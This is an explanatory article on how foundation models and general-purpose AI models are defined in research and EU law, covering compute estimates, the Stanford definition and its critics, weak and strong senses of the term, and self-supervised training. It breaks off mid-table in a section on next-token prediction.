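# Definitions of Foundation Models and General-Purpose AI, and the Ambiguity of "Unlabeled" Training Data

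## How a general-purpose model is trained and why its definition matters

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. European Union (EU) law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a largely overlapping class. OpenAI's GPT-5 belongs to both classes because it can draft a letter, translate it and write the computer code that sends it. Researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 to describe a change in how developers build AI. Legislators have since used it and several related terms in rules about which companies must document, test or report on their models.

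### From one task to many

Suppose a company wants software that recognizes cars in photographs. The older method is to collect several thousand photographs and pay people to mark each one "car" or "not car". Each mark is a label, a correct answer supplied separately from the picture. The company then trains a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. The numbers that govern those calculations, called parameters, start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. At each training step, the network takes in a photograph and outputs the probability that the photograph shows a car. A training program measures how far that output is from the label and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough steps, the network can recognize cars in photographs that were not in the training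 set. It can't do anything else, so a company that wants to find bicycles needs new labels and another round of training.

Training a general-purpose model starts with broad data and no particular task. To make a language model, the developer gathers text from across the internet, cleans it and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts each token from those before it, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token. Nobody has to write down the correct answer, because the text already contains it. Otherwise, training follows the same steps of prediction, error and adjustment as for the car detector, but on a much larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training runs that process billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of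 thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. A base model continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. They train the model further on examples of good responses and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The reward can come from people's preferences between two responses or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

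Adaptation fits the pretrained model to a particular use. A hospital might train it further on radiological images. A shop that wants to sort its mail into complaints and inquiries can often skip further training and type an instruction into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. The car detector needed all its labels before it could do anything, but a pretrained model needs only a few labels for a particular task, if any, and these are added after pretraining. One expensive pretraining run therefore serves thousands of products.

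Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more data. Definitions written around pretraining fit current models less well, because a growing part of what makes these models capable happens after pretraining.

### Counting training compute

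Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another across a long passage, which is usually small. It also needs a correction for models that switch on only some of their parameters for any given token; N is then the number in use.

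The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), in which the EU's executive explains how it reads the law, include several worked cases. One is a language model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.54 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.66 × 10²³ FLOP.

Because training compute depends on the product of N and D, a small model can take more compute than a large one, as two other models in the same annex show. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to about 1.3 × 10²³. The smaller model has less than a sixth of the parameters but took about 1.7 times the compute, so rules based on parameter count and on compute would rank the two models in opposite orders.

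An analyst who lacks N and D can instead estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. The European Commission does this for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent use, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. Developers can make such estimates before training begins, which is much of their appeal to a regulator. But compute measures only the effort put into training, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

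### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Most people use a model only through a system such as ChatGPT, which joins several models, including GPT-5, to a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that, for present-day neural networks, the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network's calculations. The system is the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A system may also contain separate filters that block harmful requests or answers, so the same model can be well guarded in one product and unguarded in another.

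Different companies often control the different parts. For example, company A might train a model, company B might build a customer-service chatbot on it and sell the chatbot, and an airline might put the chatbot on its website. Under the EU AI Act (2024), company A is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and company B is the provider of an AI system, because each develops its product, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The airline is a deployer, which Article 3(4) of the Act, reproduced in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), defines as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. In ordinary speech company B also "deploys" A's model, and a reader who applies that meaning to the Act will assign the duties to the wrong company.

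The three depend on one another for information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how this works for personal data in high-risk uses. The deployer has to assess the effect on data protection and needs facts from the system provider to do so. The system provider has to get some of those facts from the company that trained the model.

Courts and regulators have already faced cases that turned on the distinction between a model and the system built around it. In China's AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components added at the system level had elicited the obscene output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind it. The service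 returned after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system but would not have removed any personal data the model had absorbed.

The term "AI model" is less well defined than "AI system". In a review of 896 academic records and more than 80 policy and standards documents, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model". Some documents define a subtype, such as "general-purpose AI model", without defining "model".

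### What a legal definition does

A descriptive definition records how people use a word, or groups things that are worth discussing together. It can use words like "typically" and "generally" and leave border cases open, because researchers can disagree about those cases without losing anything. A legal definition determines which companies have certain duties, so it has to classify every model, preferably in a way that the company can work out in advance.

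Definitions of general-purpose AI can disagree about the same model. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of the shapes of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related problems such as predicting how proteins interact. The European Commission's definition starts with a compute threshold and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. AlphaFold 3 generates none of these, so it presumably falls outside the EU class, although the guidelines leave room for exceptions. Neither classification is wrong, because Bengio and colleagues were surveying a technology, while the Commission had to tell companies whether to prepare documentation.

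According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must normally keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. If the model carries systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models), the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

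These duties took effect in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks after that date, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

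The case for placing duties on a model, and not only on its uses, rests on how developers train it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. A regulator who inspects only the airline's chatbot will not learn whether the model inside it can help someone attack a computer network.

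Most lawmakers have not drawn the line this argument requires. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found twenty binding instruments with provisions relevant to general-purpose AI. Only five of these instruments define general-purpose AI or a similar class. The other fifteen impose duties without specifying which models they cover. Only the EU distinguishes models from systems in binding law.

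### Different features, and one ambiguous word

Existing definitions use different features to identify these models. Schwab and colleagues coded 52 legal and policy definitions for six features: large scale, a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabeled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and high potential impact. Training on unlabeled data was the most common, appearing in 22 definitions. More than two thirds omit the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what "general-purpose" refers to. Eighteen include none of the six features because they define generative AI by the kind of content it produces.

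Scale and range of tasks do not always occur together. A weather model can use enormous compute to do one job, while a compact language model can do hundreds of jobs with a fraction of that compute. Both models will be classified differently under a definition based on scale than under one based on range of tasks, so their developers' duties will depend on which definition the legislature chose.

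People also mean different things by "unlabeled data." An image generator, for example, may be trained on pictures and their captions from the web. These data are unlabeled in the sense that the developer paid nobody to annotate the pictures, but labeled in the sense that each picture comes with separate text describing it, as a label such as "car" would. Raw text is ambiguous for a different reason, because no person has annotated it but the training program still scores every prediction against a correct answer. Post-training then commonly adds examples and judgments from people, so whether the finished model was "trained on unlabeled data" also depends on whether the phrase covers only pretraining or the later stages too.

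This ambiguity also affects the count of 22. Schwab and colleagues describe the feature as training on "vast amounts of unlabeled data, such as through self-supervised learning", in which the training targets come from the data itself. Definitions that mention self-supervision but never use the word "unlabeled", such as the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model, apparently go into the same category. The count therefore doesn't establish how many of the drafters had unlabeled data in mind, or in which sense.

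## The Stanford definition of a foundation model

In August 2021, more than 100 people at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), which introduced the term "foundation model" for models such as GPT-3. The report defines a foundation model as "any model that is trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" and that "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned) to a wide range of downstream tasks". Fine-tuning adapts a model by training it further, and downstream tasks are the jobs people give a model after pretraining. The report's examples include BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words; GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that continues text; and CLIP, which matches images with text.

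The report's definition also circulates without the parenthesis, as a model "trained on broad data at scale". Scale is a condition in that wording. In the version with the parenthesis, "generally" modifies both "self-supervision" and "at scale", so on a literal reading a small model trained in some other way could still qualify. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who coordinated the project, used the parenthesis when they answered their critics in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in October 2021. Neither wording contains a number or the word "unlabeled".

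### The definition phrase by phrase

"Any model" covers every architecture and every kind of data. It excludes systems, because Bommasani and colleagues treat the foundation model as one component of an AI system. GPT-5 can therefore qualify, but ChatGPT can't, because it is a system. The phrase doesn't specify how much further training turns an adapted model into a new foundation model, and Bommasani and colleagues give no rule for this. They count Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI trained starting from GPT-3, as a foundation model in its own right.

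A foundation model must be trained on broad data. This excludes the car detector of the previous section, whose training set was relevant to only one question, but the paper gives no measure of breadth. It lists text, images, audio, video, sensor readings and text paired with images as forms of broad data. Stanford HAI also counts models of proteins and molecules as foundation models. Breadth therefore can't mean coverage of many subjects, because a collection of protein sequences covers one subject, though it may contain millions of different proteins.

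The definition does not require self-supervision, since the word "generally" in the parenthesis makes it only typical of foundation models. In the early 2010s, researchers pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs annotated by people, and then fine-tuned them to find or outline objects. These classifiers were adaptable and their data were arguably broad, so they come close to meeting the definition even though people supplied the training targets. Bommasani and colleagues call them forerunners, and explain that the field moved to self-supervision because annotation costs money, which limits the amount of training data. This practical reason for preferring self-supervision does not justify excluding models trained in other ways.

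Two chapters of the same report are stricter. The chapter on the philosophy of understanding says that no precise technical definition exists, but calls self-supervision "arguably" the one defining characteristic that all foundation models share. The law chapter defines a foundation model as "any self-supervised pretrained model" used to adapt quickly to new contexts with little supervised learning. An ImageNet classifier would not qualify under either chapter. The law chapter refers readers to the introduction for "an expanded definition", evidently acknowledging that its own is narrower. Some later papers also treat self-supervision as a requirement rather than a typical feature. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025), for example, lists self-supervised or unsupervised training among the criteria it attributes to Bommasani and colleagues.

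The definition also requires that a model "can be adapted", so a model may qualify before anyone has adapted it. Bommasani and colleagues count prompting as adaptation, so the parameters need not change. The phrase does not limit how much effort adaptation may take. Without such a limit, the condition excludes very little, because an engineer with enough new data can retrain almost any neural network for another job. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) adds one by restating the definition with "relatively little additional training".

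The phrase "a wide range of downstream tasks" accounts for most of the definition's exclusions. The weather model of the previous section fails this condition, no matter how much data it was trained on. But nobody can count tasks without first deciding what one task is. Translation among 100 languages could be one task or 9,900, one for each ordered pair. A biologist may see several tasks in a protein model that can predict both how proteins bind and which viral mutations will evade a vaccine, while someone comparing it with GPT-3 may see only one, protein analysis.

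### Why the authors chose "foundation"

Bommasani and colleagues rejected all the names already in use. "Language model" was too narrow, because the class includes models of images and other data. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. "Self-supervised model" was, as Stanford HAI explains, too specific to the training objective. This last reason supports the looser reading of "generally", because the name is too specific only if the class includes models trained in other ways.

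The Stanford researchers considered "general-purpose model", which is close to the term EU law later adopted, a better fit because it conveys the range of uses. But they objected that both it and "multi-purpose model" obscure the fact that these models are unfinished and need to be adapted. "Task-agnostic model" described the training but not its consequences for the products built on the model. Members of the new Center for Research on Foundation Models then held a tournament among candidates that included "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model". They chose "foundation model" because a foundation comes first and is of little use until someone builds on it.

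This reasoning describes the base models of 2021 better than a current model that post-training has already made ready for conversation. The name fits such a model less well, but the definition still covers it, because the definition requires only that people can adapt a model, whether or not they need to.

### Emergence and homogenization

The report describes the importance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a behavior arises from training without anyone explicitly building it. Homogenization means that developers in many fields rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same few models. Bommasani and colleagues trace both through the history of AI. From the 1990s, machine-learning programs learned from examples how to do a task, and one general algorithm could be used for many applications. Around 2010, deep neural networks began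 to learn the important features of an image or sentence, which experts had previously specified by hand, and one architecture could be used for many applications. With foundation models, whole abilities emerge from training, and many applications share the same trained model.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* uses GPT-3 as its main example of emergence. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and it can take on a new task from a description in the prompt. OpenAI had neither trained it specifically to do this nor expected it to. The paper's example of homogenization is language processing, where by 2021 developers were adapting almost all of the best models from a handful that included BERT. An improvement to BERT benefited every model built on it, and a bias in BERT could spread to all of them too. The paper's main concern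 is the combination of the two, because emergence makes a model's flaws hard to foresee and homogenization copies those flaws into every product built on it.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt accepted both themes but thought the report had misdescribed emergence. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he argues that behavior nobody explicitly constructed is the mark of a self-organizing system. He uses "emergence" to mean a qualitative change that results from varying a quantity, as when ice melts at a certain temperature. Arithmetic in GPT-3, for instance, appeared with a 30-fold increase in model size. His definition is easier to test, because a researcher can vary a model's size and look for the change. He also adds inertia as a drawback of homogenization that the report underplays. He estimates that a new capability becomes ubiquitous in six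 months to five years, while institutions often need years or decades to respond.

Neither property is part of the definition. A model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks is a foundation model even if it never surprises its developers and nobody else builds on it.

### Objections to the name and the concept

Critics responded within weeks, mostly to the word "foundation". *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) starts from the word's ordinary meaning. A programmer can write a word processor because the operating system underneath stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability, and GPT-3 had no comparable reliability. When Marcus and Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued that the person drank it and was now dead. They also cite the linguist Allyson Ettinger's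 finding that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". They argue that the report described what large pretrained models might do but largely passed over what a real foundation for AI would need, such as common sense and a working model of the world.

Some of Marcus and Davis's evidence is out of date. They wrote that foundation models had no natural way to interface with databases, but developers have since connected the models to search engines and other software. Their objection to the word "foundation" depends less on such examples, because a language model still comes with no guarantee comparable to a file system's.

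Bommasani and Liang replied that they had never claimed such reliability. They had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" partly because people can speak of shaky foundations, and Stanford HAI describes existing models as shaky "in significant ways". They also denied that these models alone are the foundation of AI. Their reply accurately reflects the report, which states that nobody yet knows whether the foundation is trustworthy. But the same passage gives another reason for choosing the word, which was to connote the importance of stability, safety and security. The name therefore describes the models' role and expresses a hope that they will have these qualities, but people who haven't read the report may think it means they already do.

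In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Jitendra Malik (2021), a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, questions the suggestion that large language models provide a template for all AI research, though he concedes that this claim may be stronger than intended. He holds that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world. Because language models lack that grounding, he calls them "castles in the air", though useful ones. He does not object to the method itself, since his own group helped pioneer ImageNet pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

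Bommasani and Liang replied that foundation models include more than language models and that some are already grounded. They cited CLIP, trained on images and text from the internet, and MERLOT, trained on YouTube videos with transcribed speech. This answers only part of Malik's objection, because both models learned from recordings of the world, while the hypothesis he defends also requires a learner that acts and observes the results.

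The Stanford authors came closest to conceding the complaint that the new term separated the models from their history. In December 2020, Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on large language models. In *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Tech Brew that people who searched for the new term would not find that episode, and that the rebranding cut the models off from earlier criticism. Bommasani and Liang acknowledged the risk. They argued that writers should supply the missing context, and that calling something a foundation makes its defects more serious because so much else rests on it. Their answer depends on writers supplying that context, though nothing in the term prompts them to.

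### Whether "broad" can work in law

All these critics could agree on which models belong to the class, even if they dislike its name. Regulators have to decide which models belong. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) addresses this problem in an appendix to its proposal for rules on highly capable foundation models. It quotes the Stanford definition without the words about self-supervision. That leaves two features a regulator could check, the breadth of the training data and the range of downstream tasks.

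They try to sharpen the test by counting a dataset as broad if it contains "data on many economically or strategically useful tasks". CommonCrawl, a large public collection of web text, meets this test, but weather data do not. They also judge that a large language model clearly qualifies on the range of tasks, while a model that only generates music has far fewer uses.

The test settles the easy cases, but it replaces the vagueness of "broad" with that of "many" and "useful". Forecasts matter to farmers, airlines and electricity companies, so the developer of a weather model could argue that its data bear on several valuable tasks. A regulator would have to reply that these are all uses of one task, which again raises the problem of how to count tasks. Music is also unsettled, since Stanford HAI includes it among the areas where researchers are working on foundation models. The two features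 are also no longer independent if tasks define the breadth of the data.

Anderljung and colleagues conclude that the concepts may be too vague for regulation. They want a definition that can be applied before training begins, because the rules they have in mind would cover development as well as release. It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply and flexible enough to allow for technical progress. The Stanford wording is flexible but imprecise. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that judges and regulators often interpret vague terms, but think a regulator could do better by listing types of architecture, such as transformer-based language models (the transformer is the network design behind BERT and GPT-3), or expected behaviors, such as competent answers on many topics. A planned model with a listed feature would then count as a foundation model. However,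 a list of architectures needs revision whenever developers adopt a new design, and a list of behaviors requires a forecast of what an untrained model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues find none of the options fully satisfying.

Researchers have encountered the same vagueness outside legal contexts. *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* (2025) argues that scientists in that field apply the term inconsistently and too early, and proposes its own definition.

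### Stanford's current glossary

Stanford HAI, which introduced the term, now explains it differently. *What are Foundation Models?*, an entry in its AI glossary, describes them as "large-scale AI models, often transformers", trained on vast amounts of broad and diverse data and adaptable to a wide variety of tasks. It adds that they typically have billions of parameters, but mentions neither self-supervision nor labels.

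Broad data and adaptability therefore remain part of the definition, while size, once peripheral, has become central. Dhaliwal (2026), in *A few notes on the scalar foundations of foundation models*, likewise treats massive scale as the one feature that all forms of foundation model share. By contrast, *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* holds that the defining characteristic is the breadth of what a model learns in pretraining, not size alone.

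The choice matters for small models such as BERT, one of the original examples, whose larger version has about 340 million parameters. In the glossary, "typically" allows for BERT, but "large-scale" may exclude it, since it is now much smaller than the leading models. Under the 2021 definition with "generally", BERT's size doesn't matter.

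## Weak and strong senses of "foundation model"

Researchers apply the term "foundation model" to GPT-3, which can take on a new task from a description in the prompt. They also apply it to networks that take only brain scans as input and need further training for each new task. Both senses occur in the literature, usually without comment. They have no established names, so they are called the "weak sense" and "strong sense" here.

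In the weak sense, a foundation model is any large pretrained model that people reuse for several tasks. It meets three conditions:

- Its developers pretrained it on a dataset that is large by the standards of its field.
- People use it for more than one task.
- Those uses all start from the same pretrained parameters, however much further training each one takes.

The data may come from a single field, and any training method will do. The strong sense asks for more:

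- The training data are broad, covering many subjects or activities.
- Pretraining generally uses self-supervision, although this is typical rather than required.
- The model handles a wide range of tasks competently, including some that its developers did not foresee.
- It takes on a new task with little or no adaptation, for example from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt.

The Stanford definition falls between the weak and strong senses. It requires broad data and a wide range of tasks, but it allows as much fine-tuning as a task needs. A model that meets the last condition of the strong sense is already ready to use, unlike the unfinished models that Bommasani and colleagues had in mind.

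### Any-task inference

McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, draw a similar line. They separate models that need fine-tuning from models capable of "any-task inference", which can attempt any task in a given domain without further training. They define the second kind as a procedure

**P: X × T → 𝒫(Y)**

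where X is the set of possible inputs, T the set of tasks, Y the set of possible answers and 𝒫(Y) the set of probability distributions over those answers. In a hospital, the input might be a patient's record and the task might be to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The procedure then returns a probability for "yes" and one for "no".

This definition includes only the last condition of the strong sense. It sets no standard of accuracy, so a model that answers every question badly still qualifies. It doesn't require self-supervision either. One of the examples is TabPFN, a model for tables of data, which was trained on artificially generated prediction problems that included the answers. Given a new table, it uses rows with known answers to predict the answer for another row, without changing its parameters.

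The definition also doesn't require breadth, because whoever applies it chooses the set of tasks, T. A model that predicts a fixed list of medical outcomes qualifies if T contains only those outcomes. McDermott and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that any claim about such a model has to specify T.

Their two ways of building these models differ in how they handle unforeseen tasks. In one, developers train a model on the sequence of events in patients' records, and the model simulates possible futures for a new patient. To estimate the chance of readmission within 30 days, an analyst generates many futures and counts the share in which the patient is readmitted by then. For a 7-day estimate, the analyst can recount the same futures. The same model can be used for any question an analyst can answer by reading a simulated future, including questions nobody had in mind during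 training. In the other design, the model takes the question as an input alongside the record and answers it directly. This avoids simulation, but the mathematical guarantees cover only the tasks in T.

The number of tasks a model can handle is poor evidence of a wide range, as the hospital example also shows. Predicting readmission within 7 days and predicting it within 30 days are different tasks in this framework, because for a patient who returns on day 20 the correct answer is no for the first and yes for the second. A hospital model could therefore handle a separate task for every time limit without handling any outside medicine.

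### The drift toward the weak sense

Early accounts of foundation models often stressed what the models could do without retraining. In *Foundation models in brief*, Schneider (2022) set out to distinguish them sharply from earlier deep learning, and identified in-context learning as their novel behavior. In in-context learning, a user supplies a query and a few examples, and the model answers without having been trained on such queries.

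Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, observed that the term had broadened until it could apply to any model trained on "a subjectively large set of data". *An overview of domain-specific foundation model* (2024) surveys models for telecommunications, autonomous driving, mathematics, medicine, law, the arts and finance. It treats "domain-specific foundation model" as an ordinary category, although the phrase is nearly a contradiction under the strong sense.

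Some developers train these models from scratch on data from one field, while others add specialist knowledge to a general-purpose model. This difference makes it harder to decide whether the models count as foundation models. A legal model built the second way was trained on broad data and may still be able to translate a recipe, even if its owner offers it only to lawyers. It is narrow because of how people use it, unlike a model trained only on telecommunications signals, which is limited by what it learned.

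*foundation models for science*, an undated note on a researcher's website, describes foundation models even more loosely, as pretrained models that excel at turning one class of input data into another class of scientifically relevant output. A model that only predicts the next frame of a two-dimensional simulation could meet that description.

### A stricter definition for computational science

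Computational scientists use computers to simulate physical systems such as airflow over a wing. Youngsoo Choi of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and colleagues wrote *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* because they saw researchers in this field adopting the label without showing that their models deserved it. They argue that this dilutes the term, makes it harder to compare models fairly and weakens scientific rigor. Their definition has five parts:

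- The model is data-driven, meaning that it learns from simulations, measurements or observations.
- Its training covers "a broad distribution of scientific application types or physical systems".
- It generalizes widely across scientific problems, computational domains, tasks and physical conditions.
- It does so without retraining from scratch or changes to its structure.
- It serves as a reusable base.

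The third part is the most demanding. A model should work for both fluids and solids, and on shapes and materials it was not trained on. It should also handle different kinds of task, such as predicting how a system will behave and inferring an unknown property from measurements. The fourth part permits fine-tuning, though Choi and colleagues say it should be minimal.

Choi and colleagues take their standard from the finite element method, which engineers have long used to simulate bridges, fluids and electromagnetic fields. The method divides an object into small pieces and solves the physical equations across them. Engineers can reuse the same software for a new problem by changing the inputs. The method doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't learn from data, but they want a foundation model to be comparably general.

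Few existing models come close. MACE-MP-0, trained on more than 150,000 inorganic crystal structures, can simulate solids, liquids and gases without retraining, but Choi and colleagues object that it works only at the scale of atoms and doesn't build in physical laws. The second objection goes beyond their definition, which lists consistency with physical laws as desirable but not essential.

Choi and colleagues judge their own proposal more generously. It is a version of the finite element method that learns its building blocks from data. To show that it generalizes across types of equation, they trained one network on both the Poisson equation and the Burgers equation. Average errors were about 6 percent and 1 percent. These equations describe very different behavior, but two equations are weak evidence for a claim about a whole field, especially since Choi and colleagues call a rival model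 limited after tests on three related equations.

The definition is strong by the standards of one discipline, but a model could satisfy it without being able to process text. Choi and colleagues also leave open whether a model for fluids alone could qualify if it were general enough within that specialty. If it could, a model would only need to be general within whatever specialty its developer chose.

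### The criteria for brain-imaging models

Ghamizi, Kanli and colleagues faced a more practical problem in *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?*, a 2025 review. They had to decide which papers to include. Starting from the Stanford definition, they specified what diverse training data would mean for medical scans. A brain-imaging model counts as a foundation model if its training data include at least one of the following:

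- two imaging technologies, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT)
- images of two organs, one of them the brain
- two brain diseases or disorders

These alternatives concern the data and do not specify the number of tasks. Ghamizi and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses brain tumors from either MRI or CT scans. It qualifies, even though diagnosing tumors may be its only task. On this point their criteria are looser than the weak sense, although they say elsewhere that brain foundation models generally handle more than one task.

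Under these criteria, the review included 86 models. Only 20 percent learned both a diagnostic task, such as outlining a tumor, and a non-diagnostic one, such as retrieving similar scans. The review also lists self-supervised or unsupervised training as a criterion, but only about half the models used one of the two main self-supervised methods in pretraining. Many of the others may have started from a model trained that way, since 59 percent of the 86 began with existing parameters. In practice, the review selected models by the diversity of their scans.

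### Testing the two senses

The table applies both senses to six models. The satellite-imagery model is one of those Choi and colleagues assess, and BrainSegFounder is one of the 86 brain-imaging models. The hospital model is the one that simulates patients' futures, and the weather model is the single-purpose one from the first section.

| Model | Broad data | Wide range, including unforeseen tasks | Little or no adaptation | Weak sense | Strong sense |
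|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BERT | Yes | Only with further training | No | Yes | No |
| Satellite-imagery model | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| BrainSegFounder | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hospital model | No | Only within patients' records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weather model | No | No | No | No | No |

BrainSegFounder's developers used self-supervision to train it first on scans of healthy brains and then on scans showing signs of disease. They could then fine-tune it for specific tasks. On a standard brain tumor outlining test, it scored about 91 out of 100 for overlap with the reference outlines. The model is clearly useful, and its training followed the same pattern of pretraining and adaptation as a language model's. But it isn't a foundation model in the strong sense, because its data cover only one organ and each new task requires further training.

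The weather model is not a foundation model even in the weak sense, because it does one job. If engineers fine-tuned copies of it to predict floods and the output of solar farms, the original would become one in the weak sense without any change to the model itself. The satellite-imagery model already qualifies in that sense. Its developers pretrained it on more than a terabyte of images and fine-tuned it to map floods, outline burned land, fill in areas hidden by cloud and identify crops. Choi and colleagues call it one of the most complete domain-specific foundation models in its field. It would still be too narrow for the strong sense, at least by the test that Anderljung and colleagues use to classify weather data as narrow.

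BERT is the hardest case for the strong sense. It was trained on broad data and has many uses, but a company that wanted to sort complaints from inquiries would normally fine-tune BERT on labeled messages, whereas it could simply instruct GPT-3. McDermott and colleagues leave BERT out of their study for this reason. Yet BERT was one of Stanford's original examples, and *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022) lists it beside GPT-3 among the large models for which Stanford coined the term. A definition that excludes BERT therefore doesn't match the term's original meaning.

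### The case for each sense

The weak sense matches how many researchers work. Hospitals have few specialist-annotated scans, so a research group pretrains one model on a large collection and fine-tunes it for each diagnosis. That model is a foundation in the sense of a shared base, even if it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Artificial Intuition's *How foundational are the Foundation models?*, an undated blog post, defends a more demanding version of this view. It would count any model that transfers to new tasks in its own domain at or near the best available performance, with or without fine-tuning.

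However, "pretrained model" already describes this practice. The weak sense includes even the ImageNet classifiers of the early 2010s, which predate the term "foundation model" by years. When a medical paper uses the term this way in its title, readers learn little more than that the model was pretrained.

The strong sense keeps the term informative because it lets a reader expect a model that can attempt a new task without a new training set. McDermott and colleagues argue for reserving the term in a similar way, since "self-supervised" and "transfer learning" can continue to describe the other properties. This expectation matters when researchers judge whether a model should be called a foundation model. *On foundation models for time series*, a researcher's blog post, discusses a comparison in which traditional methods matched or beat the foundation models on 17 of 100 forecasting tasks,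 and its author is unsure whether such a model can be "truly foundational". Losing to a single-task model is not disqualifying in itself, since McDermott and colleagues show that even the best possible any-task model can't outperform the best possible model for a single task. But the traditional methods in this comparison were simple baselines, so the losses do count against a claim of wide competence.

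The drawback of the strong sense is its unclear boundary. "Little" adaptation is a matter of degree, and outsiders rarely know which tasks a developer foresaw, especially when post-training has covered thousands of them. A model can also cross the boundary without a change to its parameters. McDermott and colleagues note that models like BERT could in theory perform any-task inference too, though researchers have explored this less. If someone found a reliable way to instruct BERT, it would move from the weak sense to the strong one.

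Both senses are acceptable, but a claim that holds for one may not hold for the other. Evidence that GPT-3 can do things its developers never planned is no reason to expect the same of a brain-scan model that is also called a foundation model. Authors can prevent that inference by stating the model's field and the adaptation it requires, as in "a foundation model for brain MRI that needs fine-tuning for each task".

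## Self-supervision and next-token prediction

Language models learn mostly by next-token prediction, a form of self-supervised learning that can turn any text into training examples without an annotator.

### From a sentence to a loss

Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at nine tomorrow" and treat each word as one token. A program can cut it into five examples:

| Input | Training target |
|---|---|
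| The | ferry |
| The ferry | leaves |
| The ferry leaves | at |
| The ferry leaves at | nine |
| The ferry leaves at nine | tomorrow |

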